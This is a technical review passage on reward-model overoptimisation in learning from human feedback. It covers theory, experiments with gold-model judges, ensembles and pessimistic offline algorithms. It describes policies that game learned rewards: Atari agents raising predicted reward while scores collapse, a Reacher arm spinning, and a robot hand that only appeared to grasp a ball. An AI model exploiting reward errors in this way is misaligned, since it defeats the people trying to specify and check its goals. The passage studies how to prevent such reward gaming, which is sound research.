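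Without such a limit, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential, with light-tailed ones. Suppose one response in a billion has a learned reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in ten thousand adds 100 to the average learned reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.001. The other responses keep almost the same probabilities, so the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward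 without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those that the larger model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. This suggests that the most extreme mistakes are not typical of real reward models. It doesn't rule out moderate mistakes on moderately rare responses, and Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

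*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends penalising the χ² divergence between the policies' visit frequencies instead of the KL divergence, and proves that this improves the true reward under its definition of reward hacking. The χ² divergence averages squared probability ratios under the reference policy, so it penalises moving to a very rare response far more than KL does. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and emoji answers at one in a million, the learned reward would have to be about 180,000 for the policy to give the emoji answer 90% of the time. The average error would then be 0.18, which would be easy to notice. This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, because the constant C depends on the penalty and can be enormous for χ². However, the penalty also discourages rare good responses.

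### Whether training would produce such a reward model

Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box, so their definition of safety covers every reward model with low error, however unlikely training is to produce it. They acknowledge that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and they do not determine how much these failures explain the errors people see in practice.

The argument fails if a reward model that is wrong about rare behaviour must also be wrong about common behaviour. Suppose the chatbot's reward is a weighted sum of two features, whether the answer is harmful and whether it uses emojis, and the reward model has the same form. Comparisons of refusals with plain harmful answers determine the first weight, and comparisons of refusals with and without emojis determine the second. These two weights determine the reward of a harmful answer with emojis, even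 if no such answer appears in the data. A reward model that overrates such an answer would also have to be wrong about a common response, and the comparisons would reveal that mistake.

A neural network has no strict rule of this kind, but its inductive bias may have a similar effect if the network generalises from common to rare responses in the same way as people's preferences do. Higuchi and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such case, where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input and the reward model is a two-layer network trained on noisy numerical scores. They show that many of the network's units learn this direction, and then bound how much true reward the resulting policy loses. Even here, weakening the KL penalty too far amplifies the remaining errors, so only some penalty strengths work.

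No learning method can provide this protection for every possible true reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study one-step decisions with numerical rewards and reverse the order of the worst case. Fluri and colleagues fix the true reward and look for a bad reward model, whereas Lee and colleagues fix the learning method and look for a true reward on which it does badly. In their construction, each situation offers two actions, and the data contain the second action only once in every C choices. Whether the second action is better varies between situations, in a pattern that the learner's reward functions can only partly represent. The differences are spread over so many situations that the data can't reveal each one. For any learning method, some pattern makes the expected regret at least

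(1/48) √(Cε),

plus a term for sampling error. Here ε is the smallest average squared error that any of the learner's reward functions can achieve on the data. A hundredfold reduction in how often the second action appears makes this term ten times larger. A method can therefore escape the problem only if the true reward suits it, and whether human preferences suit neural networks is an empirical question.

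In Tien and colleagues' robotics experiments, ordinary training produced an error-regret mismatch, meaning that the learned reward had low error but the policy trained on it had high regret. In Reacher, for example, the learned reward favoured a spinning arm, although nobody had designed it to.

### Held-out accuracy as evidence

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they held out of training. This test estimates the error under the data distribution, which is only one of the two quantities that matter. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's value under the learned reward and under the true reward, with the same KL penalty in both, by

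√(average of [D_π/D]²) × √(average of [r̂ − r]²).

Both averages are over the reward model's training distribution D, and D_π is the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy.

Suppose the chatbot's reward model gives the emoji answer a reward of 1 and is otherwise correct. Its root-mean-square error is √0.001, or 0.032. For a policy that always gives the emoji answer, the first factor is 1/√0.001, or 31.6. Their product is 1, exactly how much the reward model overestimates this policy's reward. We can estimate the error from held-out data from the same source, but the first factor depends on a policy that doesn't exist until training is finished. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that, with bounded rewards, the error is bounded but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

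A held-out test will also usually miss the rare mistakes that matter. If emoji answers make up one response in a million, a test set of 10,000 pairs has only a 2% chance of containing one. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below 7 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 42 million independent tests with no failures.

A reward model's accuracy is more informative about the resulting policy when it is low than when it is high. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, low scores roughly indicated how well policies would turn out, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results in reinforcement learning. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy or started from a different base model. With a different base model, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. In a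 synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

A test on the trained policy's own output measures the reward model's error on the responses the policy now produces. If training has led the chatbot to give the emoji answer 90% of the time, someone who reads ten of its responses will almost certainly see the problem, however rare that answer was in the comparison data.

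## Experiments in which policies moved beyond the comparison data

Several teams have measured policies whose predicted reward kept rising while their true performance fell. Measuring true performance requires a known true reward, so most of the experiments replace the human judge with a program that answers according to a game score or a larger reward model.

### Comparisons from early play

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system, the judge normally compared new clips throughout training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy and the rest showed the policy as it improved. To test whether the later comparisons mattered, the team also trained reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. A simulated judge answered without mistakes, and the number of labels was about the same, at 700 per robotics task and 5,000 or more per Atari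 game.

Policies trained with these reward models performed poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers attribute this to the policy visiting different states as it learns, so that a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many points and rarely wins one, so the early clips probably contained far more information about losing than about winning.

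Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. To test the reward models from successful runs, they froze the best one for each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game score collapsed.

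Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score: the reward model fits the data badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the judge makes mistakes, or the judge wants something other than a high score. The frozen-model test largely rules out the last three. The simulated judge favoured high scores and made no mistakes, and the agents clearly succeeded in raising the predicted reward. Bad fit is also unlikely, because in most games the learned reward tracked the score reasonably well when successful agents played. The remaining explanation is that the reward model was wrong about behaviour that the new agents discovered and the original agents had rarely or never shown. The team found persistent exploitation of this kind only when the comparisons had stopped.

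### A large reward model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward, because language models have no game score and human labels are too expensive for measuring small changes in quality across hundreds of policies. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

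They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the initial policy writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is usually calculated as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9.

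Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold score to 0. The gold score then closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. With made-up values of 1 and 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25. Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

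Best-of-n sampling selects only from responses generated by the initial policy, so it can't leave that policy's support or make any response more than n times as likely as before. The gold score can therefore fall even when the comparison distribution could have produced every selected response, if few such responses appear in the training data. The best of 60,000 candidates typically ranks in the top 1/60,000 by proxy score. A training set of 90,000 comparisons contains 180,000 responses, of which only about three would rank that high for their prompts.

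Larger proxies and more data both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave no better gold score than one pass, but a single pass through four times as much data did substantially better. The proxies therefore needed new comparisons, not just longer training. The researchers warn that the 2,000-comparison threshold may be an artefact of their set-up, since some of their unpublished results partly contradicted it.

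They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This is more reassuring than the worst-case theorems, under which two reward models with equal error can produce very different policies. However, the proxies in this test all belonged to the same model family and were trained on comparisons from the same source.

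A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later work reproduced the curve in other settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, both from the OPT family of language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found the same problem in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

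### How the gain grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget K, which is the largest divergence from the initial policy that the optimiser may use, they argue that the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

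√(min{ln M, K}).

Their theory treats the reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Choosing the best of n responses raises the expected reward by up to about σ√(2 ln n) and uses a KL divergence of about ln n. A KL budget of K therefore limits the gain to σ√(2K), however good the data are.

The data also limit how much the policy can improve, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Suppose A has beaten B and nobody has compared C. With noiseless answers, the expected reward of A is μ + 0.56σ and that of B is μ − 0.56σ, but the expected reward of C is still μ. A reward model may give C a very high score, but the rewards are independent, so that score contains no information about C's true reward. Making C more likely therefore doesn't improve on the initial policy on average, and the policy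 can't do better than choose the best of the compared responses.

If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, about 2pM compared responses are available for it. Combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that achieve gains of the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the second term. They do this by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses. The bounds hold for both noiseless and Bradley-Terry answers, although noise can reduce the constant in the achievable gain.

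Returns diminish quickly under this law. If p is 1 and the KL budget isn't the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling ln M, which means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. A 10% larger gain requires raising M to the power 1.21, for example from 10,000 comparisons to about 69,000.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each. They paired these responses without reusing any, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 candidate responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score its chosen responses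 reached at any number of candidates.

They fitted a + b·f(M) to ten dataset sizes, with four choices of f. The table shows the share of variation each fit explains in four of the ten settings. Best-of-n and exponential tilting, an idealised form of KL-penalised training, gave similar results.

| Proxy and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
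| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. They provide much weaker evidence for √(ln M) over ln M, because the graph of one against the other is almost straight between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating by only about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests do favour √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but they don't distinguish the two forms for the smallest proxy.

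### A good fit from a model without extrapolation

The theory allows no extrapolation between responses, but the experiment measured almost only extrapolation. All 128 test prompts were new, and the proxies chose among newly sampled responses to them. If the rewards of different texts were independent, comparisons of the training responses would contain no information about these new texts, and no proxy would have gained anything.

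Each response appeared in only one training comparison, so the strongest evidence in its favor was a single win. Under the theory's assumptions, a response that won would have an expected reward 0.56σ above average, whether the dataset had 600 comparisons or 300,000. The law predicts growth only because the theoretical construction compares each response with many others, which this experiment did not do.

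The good fit therefore shows only that the benefit of more data was approximately logarithmic in this set-up, for proxies that generalised to new prompts. It doesn't confirm the explanation from which the researchers derived the law. The proxies may learn about kinds of responses instead of individual texts, with more data letting them distinguish more kinds. The researchers describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, which gives this interpretation some support, but they didn't measure any such kinds.

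The cause of the growth is also unclear from this design. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts more than the number of comparisons. The fitted intercept a also has no counterpart in the theory, so the fourth-power rule applies to the theoretical law but not directly to the fitted curves.

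The limit from the KL budget is more robust because its proof doesn't need the rewards of different responses to be independent. The proof does assume that each response's reward is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. On four test prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values.

### KL budgets

Limiting the KL divergence can stop optimisation before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, and it increased the gap between proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

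It is hard to choose where to stop in a real application because the gold score isn't available. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows as ln(pM), so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify adding only 4.6 to the budget. For best-of-n sampling, where the divergence is about ln n − 1, the number of candidates can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the upper and lower bounds in their theory differ by up to a factor of about two in the logarithm, so the rule gives a growth rate, not an exact stopping point.

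A KL divergence budget chosen for one method also may not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

Another approach is to fit several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. A small example with made-up scores shows the difference:

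| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad answer, one proxy wrong | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Bad answer, all proxies wrong | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean still ranks the bad answer in the second row above the good one, but the two cautious rules do not. No rule helps with the third row.

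Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimisation did not occur under the two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores, and it occurred under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

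In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling* found that one network with three output layers, which uses less compute, did about as well as three separate reward models.

These gains depend on the proxies making different mistakes. Proxies that share their comparisons, architecture and pretraining are likely to extrapolate in similar ways, because they share much of their inductive bias. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this by comparing ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Separate pretraining gave higher reward at a given KL divergence, according to an independent automatic judge, but didn't eliminate reward hacking.

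*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement within an ensemble of judges measures only the errors specific to individual judges. If all the judges make the same error on every response to a prompt, it is harmless because it doesn't change which response wins. But averaging doesn't remove a shared error that favours particular responses, and a policy can exploit it. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore not evidence that the comparisons cover a response.

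### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that adapts the reward model while the policy trains. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. The researchers found that these states were more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels. After each policy update, R2M adjusts the layers that combine the hidden states with the reward model's own representation and turn them into a score.

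Adding R2M to a reinforcement learning algorithm raised win rates by between 5.2% and 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following instructions, and by 6.3% on a summarisation task. But R2M updates the reward model without new human judgments. For each prompt, it takes the responses that the current reward model scores highest and lowest, and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. If the reward model ranks a bad new response first, the update reinforces that mistake. These gains suggest that hidden states can help a reward model generalise, but hidden states can't show what people think of behaviour that nobody has compared.

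### Other explanations for the same curve

A rising proxy score and a falling true score don't by themselves show that the policy has moved beyond the comparison data. Random error in the reward model also makes optimisation disappointing. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then adds on average

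Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

to the true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. But the true reward never falls, so noise of this kind can't produce the downward part of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute most of that part to errors outside the proxy's training distribution. This is an inference from the shape of the curve, since they did not separately measure how the proxy's errors changed as the policy moved.

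Label noise isn't necessary for a decline either, since the gold model in their experiments always produced consistent labels. Noise can make the decline worse, as the results with flipped labels show. But it had little effect on the growth curves of Aouad and colleagues, which logarithmic growth still fitted well when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

A wrong model of the human judge could produce the same pattern in practice, with people's stated approval rising while the outcome they want gets worse. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The judges were wrong about the clips they saw, so comparing a wider range of clips from the same camera angle wouldn't have helped. Experiments with a gold model can't detect this problem, because the gold model's answers are correct by definition, but comparing human with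 simulated judges can. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that simulated labels produced a well-aligned reward and human labels did not, partly because people penalised the character's death, which the game score doesn't do.

Failures caused by misleading features in the data are harder to distinguish from failures caused by poor coverage. A reward model that has learned to reward length may fail on ordinary pairs in which the shorter answer is better, which a test like the one on UltraFeedback pairs with opposed features would reveal. Or it may fail only on answers longer than any in the data, which is a problem of extrapolation. In the experiments with DPO-like methods, correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length alone doesn't explain the curve.

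In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) show that preference training can push an image generator away from the kinds of images it produced after pretraining, and that this drift is especially easy to see when the reward measures only whether text in the image is correct. Such a reward ignores visual quality even in ordinary images, so the drift alone is not evidence of extrapolation error. The images a generator can produce are also not the same as the images people have compared.

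The most direct test changes only where the comparisons come from. Christiano and colleagues came close to this by taking comparisons either from early play or from the whole of training, while keeping the judge, the type of reward model and the approximate number of labels the same. Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed during optimisation, so their main experiments don't include this change. Collecting the same number of gold labels on the optimised policy's responses would show how much of the decline in gold score comes from the source of the comparisons. If the gold score still fell with the new labels, the proxy's size, the remaining random error or the optimiser would be more likely causes.

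## Guarantees when the data cover the policy being sought

New judgments on an optimised policy's own behaviour can correct a faulty reward model, but sometimes nobody can collect them, and an algorithm has to make better use of a fixed dataset. Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. prove that some algorithms can find a policy almost as good as the best one if the data cover the best policy, even if they cover most other policies badly.

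### One unlucky answer

In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an agent chooses once among four actions. The reward is a weighted sum of two known features, with true weights −1 and 0.1. People answer n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2 and one is between actions 2 and 3.

The features of actions 1 and 2 differ by (0, 1), so their many comparisons determine the second weight precisely. Only the single comparison between actions 2 and 3 gives any information about the first weight. Action 3 is better by 1, but a person following the Bradley-Terry model will still choose action 2 27% of the time. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, which is about 1.36 here:

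| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses action 1 and earns 1.0 less than it would with action 4. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 don't help, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 as n grows. Theorem 3.9 gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the expected loss for every n above 1, although one step of the proof assumes n is above 500.

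The example relies on the important pair appearing only once, however large the dataset is. If that pair made up a fixed 1% of the comparisons, maximum likelihood would eventually find action 4 too. But a dataset of any given size can contain a direction that only a few answers measure.

### Scoring policies by their worst plausible value

Zhu and colleagues use pessimism to fix the problem. Their algorithm finds the maximum likelihood weights, then forms a confidence set around them, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons measure and wide in the others. The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest value over this set and picks the policy with the highest score.

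The last column of the table shows the effect when n is very large. A single answer in favour of action 2 rules out almost nothing, because people would give that answer 19% of the time even with the first weight at its lowest permitted value. Actions 1 and 2 therefore get very low scores, while the score of action 4 hardly changes.

With fewer comparisons, the second weight is uncertain too, and action 4 may score below 0. The algorithm then chooses action 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, actions 1 and 2 can't score above their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the algorithm never chooses them.

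Theorem 3.2 gives the general guarantee. With high probability, the loss compared with the best policy π* is at most a constant times

√[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²] × ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(π*) − v)‖.

The first factor bounds the error in the compared directions, measured with the covariance norm described earlier. The second factor measures coverage. Here φ(π*) is the average feature vector of the best policy, and v is a reference vector the user chooses. In the example, with v = 0 and λ close to 0, the coverage factor is about 1 for action 4. For action 1 it is about √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

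No comparison in the data includes action 4, but the data still cover it because its features differ from those of action 3 by (0, 1), the same difference as between actions 1 and 2. So when rewards are linear in known features, data can cover a policy without containing any of its behaviour.

The reference vector v matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the earlier example, where two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), setting v = 0 makes the coverage factor for the first action grow without limit as λ shrinks, whereas setting v = (1, 0) keeps it at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

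They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage. The same kind of guarantee holds when people rank several responses and the algorithm splits each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. The guarantee is weaker for rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, because the error bound then contains a term that more data do not remove.

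### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to almost any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works on whole trajectories and assumes at first that the transition probabilities are known. It has three steps:

1. Find r̂, the maximum likelihood reward function in the class.
2. Form a confidence set of all reward functions in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the log-likelihood of r̂.
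3. Choose the policy π that maximises the lowest value, over all r in the confidence set, of J(π; r) − J(μ_ref; r).

J(π; r) is the average return of π under r. J(μ_ref; r) is the average return under r of trajectories drawn from a reference distribution μ_ref, usually the distribution of one member of each compared pair.

A driving example shows why the algorithm subtracts the reference term. Suppose people prefer fast driving to slow driving 73% of the time, so fast driving has a return 1 higher. If returns lie between 0 and 10, slow driving could have any return from 0 to 9, and fast driving any return from 1 to 10. Suppose also that the form of the reward function fixes the return of staying parked at 5, although nobody compared parking with anything.

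Without the reference term, the worst-case value is 1 for fast driving and 5 for parking, so the algorithm chooses parking. With slow driving as the reference, fast driving is better by 1 under every reward that fits the data, while parking might be worse by 4, so the algorithm chooses fast driving. Parking could still be better than fast driving, but the data establish only that fast driving improves on slow driving.

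### Measuring coverage of one policy

Zhan and colleagues measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which depends on the target policy π_tar, the data and the class of reward functions. Let r* be the true reward. For a candidate reward r, the error in the difference in return between trajectories τ and τ′ is

e(τ, τ′) = [r*(τ) − r*(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)].

The coefficient C_r is the largest value, over all candidates r, of

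(average of e when τ comes from π_tar and τ′ from μ_ref) / √(average of e² over compared pairs),

or 0 if this is never positive. The numerator is the error in how far the target policy is ahead of the reference, and the denominator is the typical error on pairs like those that people judged. If C_r is 2, a reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on those pairs can overstate or understate the target's lead in the harmful direction by at most 0.2.

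In the earlier five-action task, half the comparisons were between segments (1,2) and (1,3), and half between (1,3) and (3,4). With (3,4) as the reference, the coefficient for (1,2) is 2, although nobody compared these two segments directly. With (2,3) as the reference, the coefficient for (1,4) is infinite, because some reward functions fit every answer and still get this difference wrong by any amount. For linear rewards with no limit on the weights, the coefficient is finite exactly when the difference satisfies the span condition. (These numbers average the squared error over the pairs actually compared. Zhan and colleagues define the coefficient with independent draws of the two trajectories, but note that their proofs also work for this version.)

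The coefficient is zero if the target policy produces the same distribution of trajectories as the reference, because the two then have equal expected reward under every reward function. With the usual choice of reference, the coefficient is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. The coefficient can be much smaller than this bound if the reward class is restricted.

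### Why only the target needs to be covered

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ chosen by FREEHAND satisfies

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ √[c C_r² κ² ln(𝒩/δ) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class, and κ measures how weakly preferences respond to differences in return. For rewards linear in d features, ln 𝒩 is roughly proportional to d. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons, as does keeping the bound the same when the coefficient doubles.

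No term in the bound depends on how well the data cover any policy other than the target. Call the quantity that FREEHAND maximises the pessimistic score. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the proof takes three steps:

1. The chosen policy's true lead over the reference is at least its pessimistic score, because the true reward is one of the rewards over which the algorithm takes the minimum.
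2. The chosen policy's pessimistic score is at least as high as the target's, because the algorithm picks the highest score.
3. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the target by at most the gap between the target's true lead and the target's pessimistic score, and C_r bounds this gap.

A greedy algorithm has no equivalent of the first step. It can choose a policy because the fitted reward overrates it, so its loss also depends on the fitted reward's errors on the policy it chose.

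The theorem is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' examples of unsafe data distributions because the agent in those examples optimises a single faulty reward model, whereas FREEHAND uses every reward function that fits the data. The true reward is among them, so the pessimistic score of the harmful answer with cat emojis can't exceed its true lead.

The target can be any policy that the data cover, and the algorithm doesn't take it as an input. If the target generates the reference distribution, C_r is zero, so with high probability the chosen policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the data.

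The guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the class and that people follow the stated preference model. The number of comparisons required grows with κ². Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 5 if returns can differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10, so the second case requires about 19 million times as many comparisons. Zhan and colleagues point out that κ can grow exponentially with the length of the task if every step earns a reward.

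They avoid this growth in a variant where people compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the return that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The constant then depends on how much return a single action can lose, which may be far less than the total return. Near-ties between actions must be rare, and the data must cover the states the best policy visits. Under these conditions, the algorithm can take the highest-rated action without a pessimistic step. But like the regret model, this variant assumes that people know what optimal behaviour would achieve.

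If the transition probabilities are unknown, FREEHAND estimates them too and takes the worst case over both rewards and transitions. This adds an error term that depends on how well the data cover the target's state-action pairs at each step.

### Whole trajectories or single steps

C_tr compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. The step coefficient, C_st, is a smaller measure. It is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's probability at a given step under the target policy to that pair's probability at the same step in the data. Zhan and colleagues show that C_tr can be exponentially larger than C_st. In the earlier ten-step task, C_st is 2 and C_tr is 1,024.

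For that task, the coefficient C_r in Theorem 1 depends on what we assume about the reward. If each action in the data is chosen independently, C_r is 22.6 when the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory and 2.2 when it must be a sum over steps. Other things being equal, assuming a sum over steps reduces the required number of comparisons by a factor of about 100.

However, Theorem 2 shows that a small step coefficient is not always enough, even if the reward is a sum over steps. The proof uses a task with one state and two actions in which only the last two steps matter. In one version, half the trajectories in the data end with action 1 and then action 2, and half end with action 2 and then action 1. Two reward functions, A and B, are possible:

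| Last two actions | Share of data | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each of these steps, so the step coefficient for the best policy is only 2. But every trajectory in the data has a return of 1 under both rewards, so people choose between them at random whichever reward is true. For any policy, the losses under A and B add up to 2, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below 1, even if it is given the exact return of every trajectory in the data.

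By Theorem 3, dependence on C_tr is also unavoidable if the reward can be any function of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues conclude that step coverage can't replace trajectory coverage without additional assumptions.

### A guarantee from step coverage

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a guarantee for comparisons of trajectories that uses only step coverage. If their function classes are accurate and their algorithm runs for enough rounds, the loss is at most of order

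H² √(C/n),

where H is the number of steps and C is the step coefficient for the best policy. This leaves out logarithmic factors, a smaller term, and constants that describe how clearly preferences reveal returns.

Doubling the length of the ten-step task multiplies H⁴ by 16, and the number of comparisons needed for a given loss rises with it. C_tr, meanwhile, rises from 1,024 to more than a million. The step-based bound is therefore far more attractive for long tasks, although the constants in the two guarantees differ. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed, but their constants depend on its behaviour over returns from 0 to H, so those constants may also grow with the length of the task.

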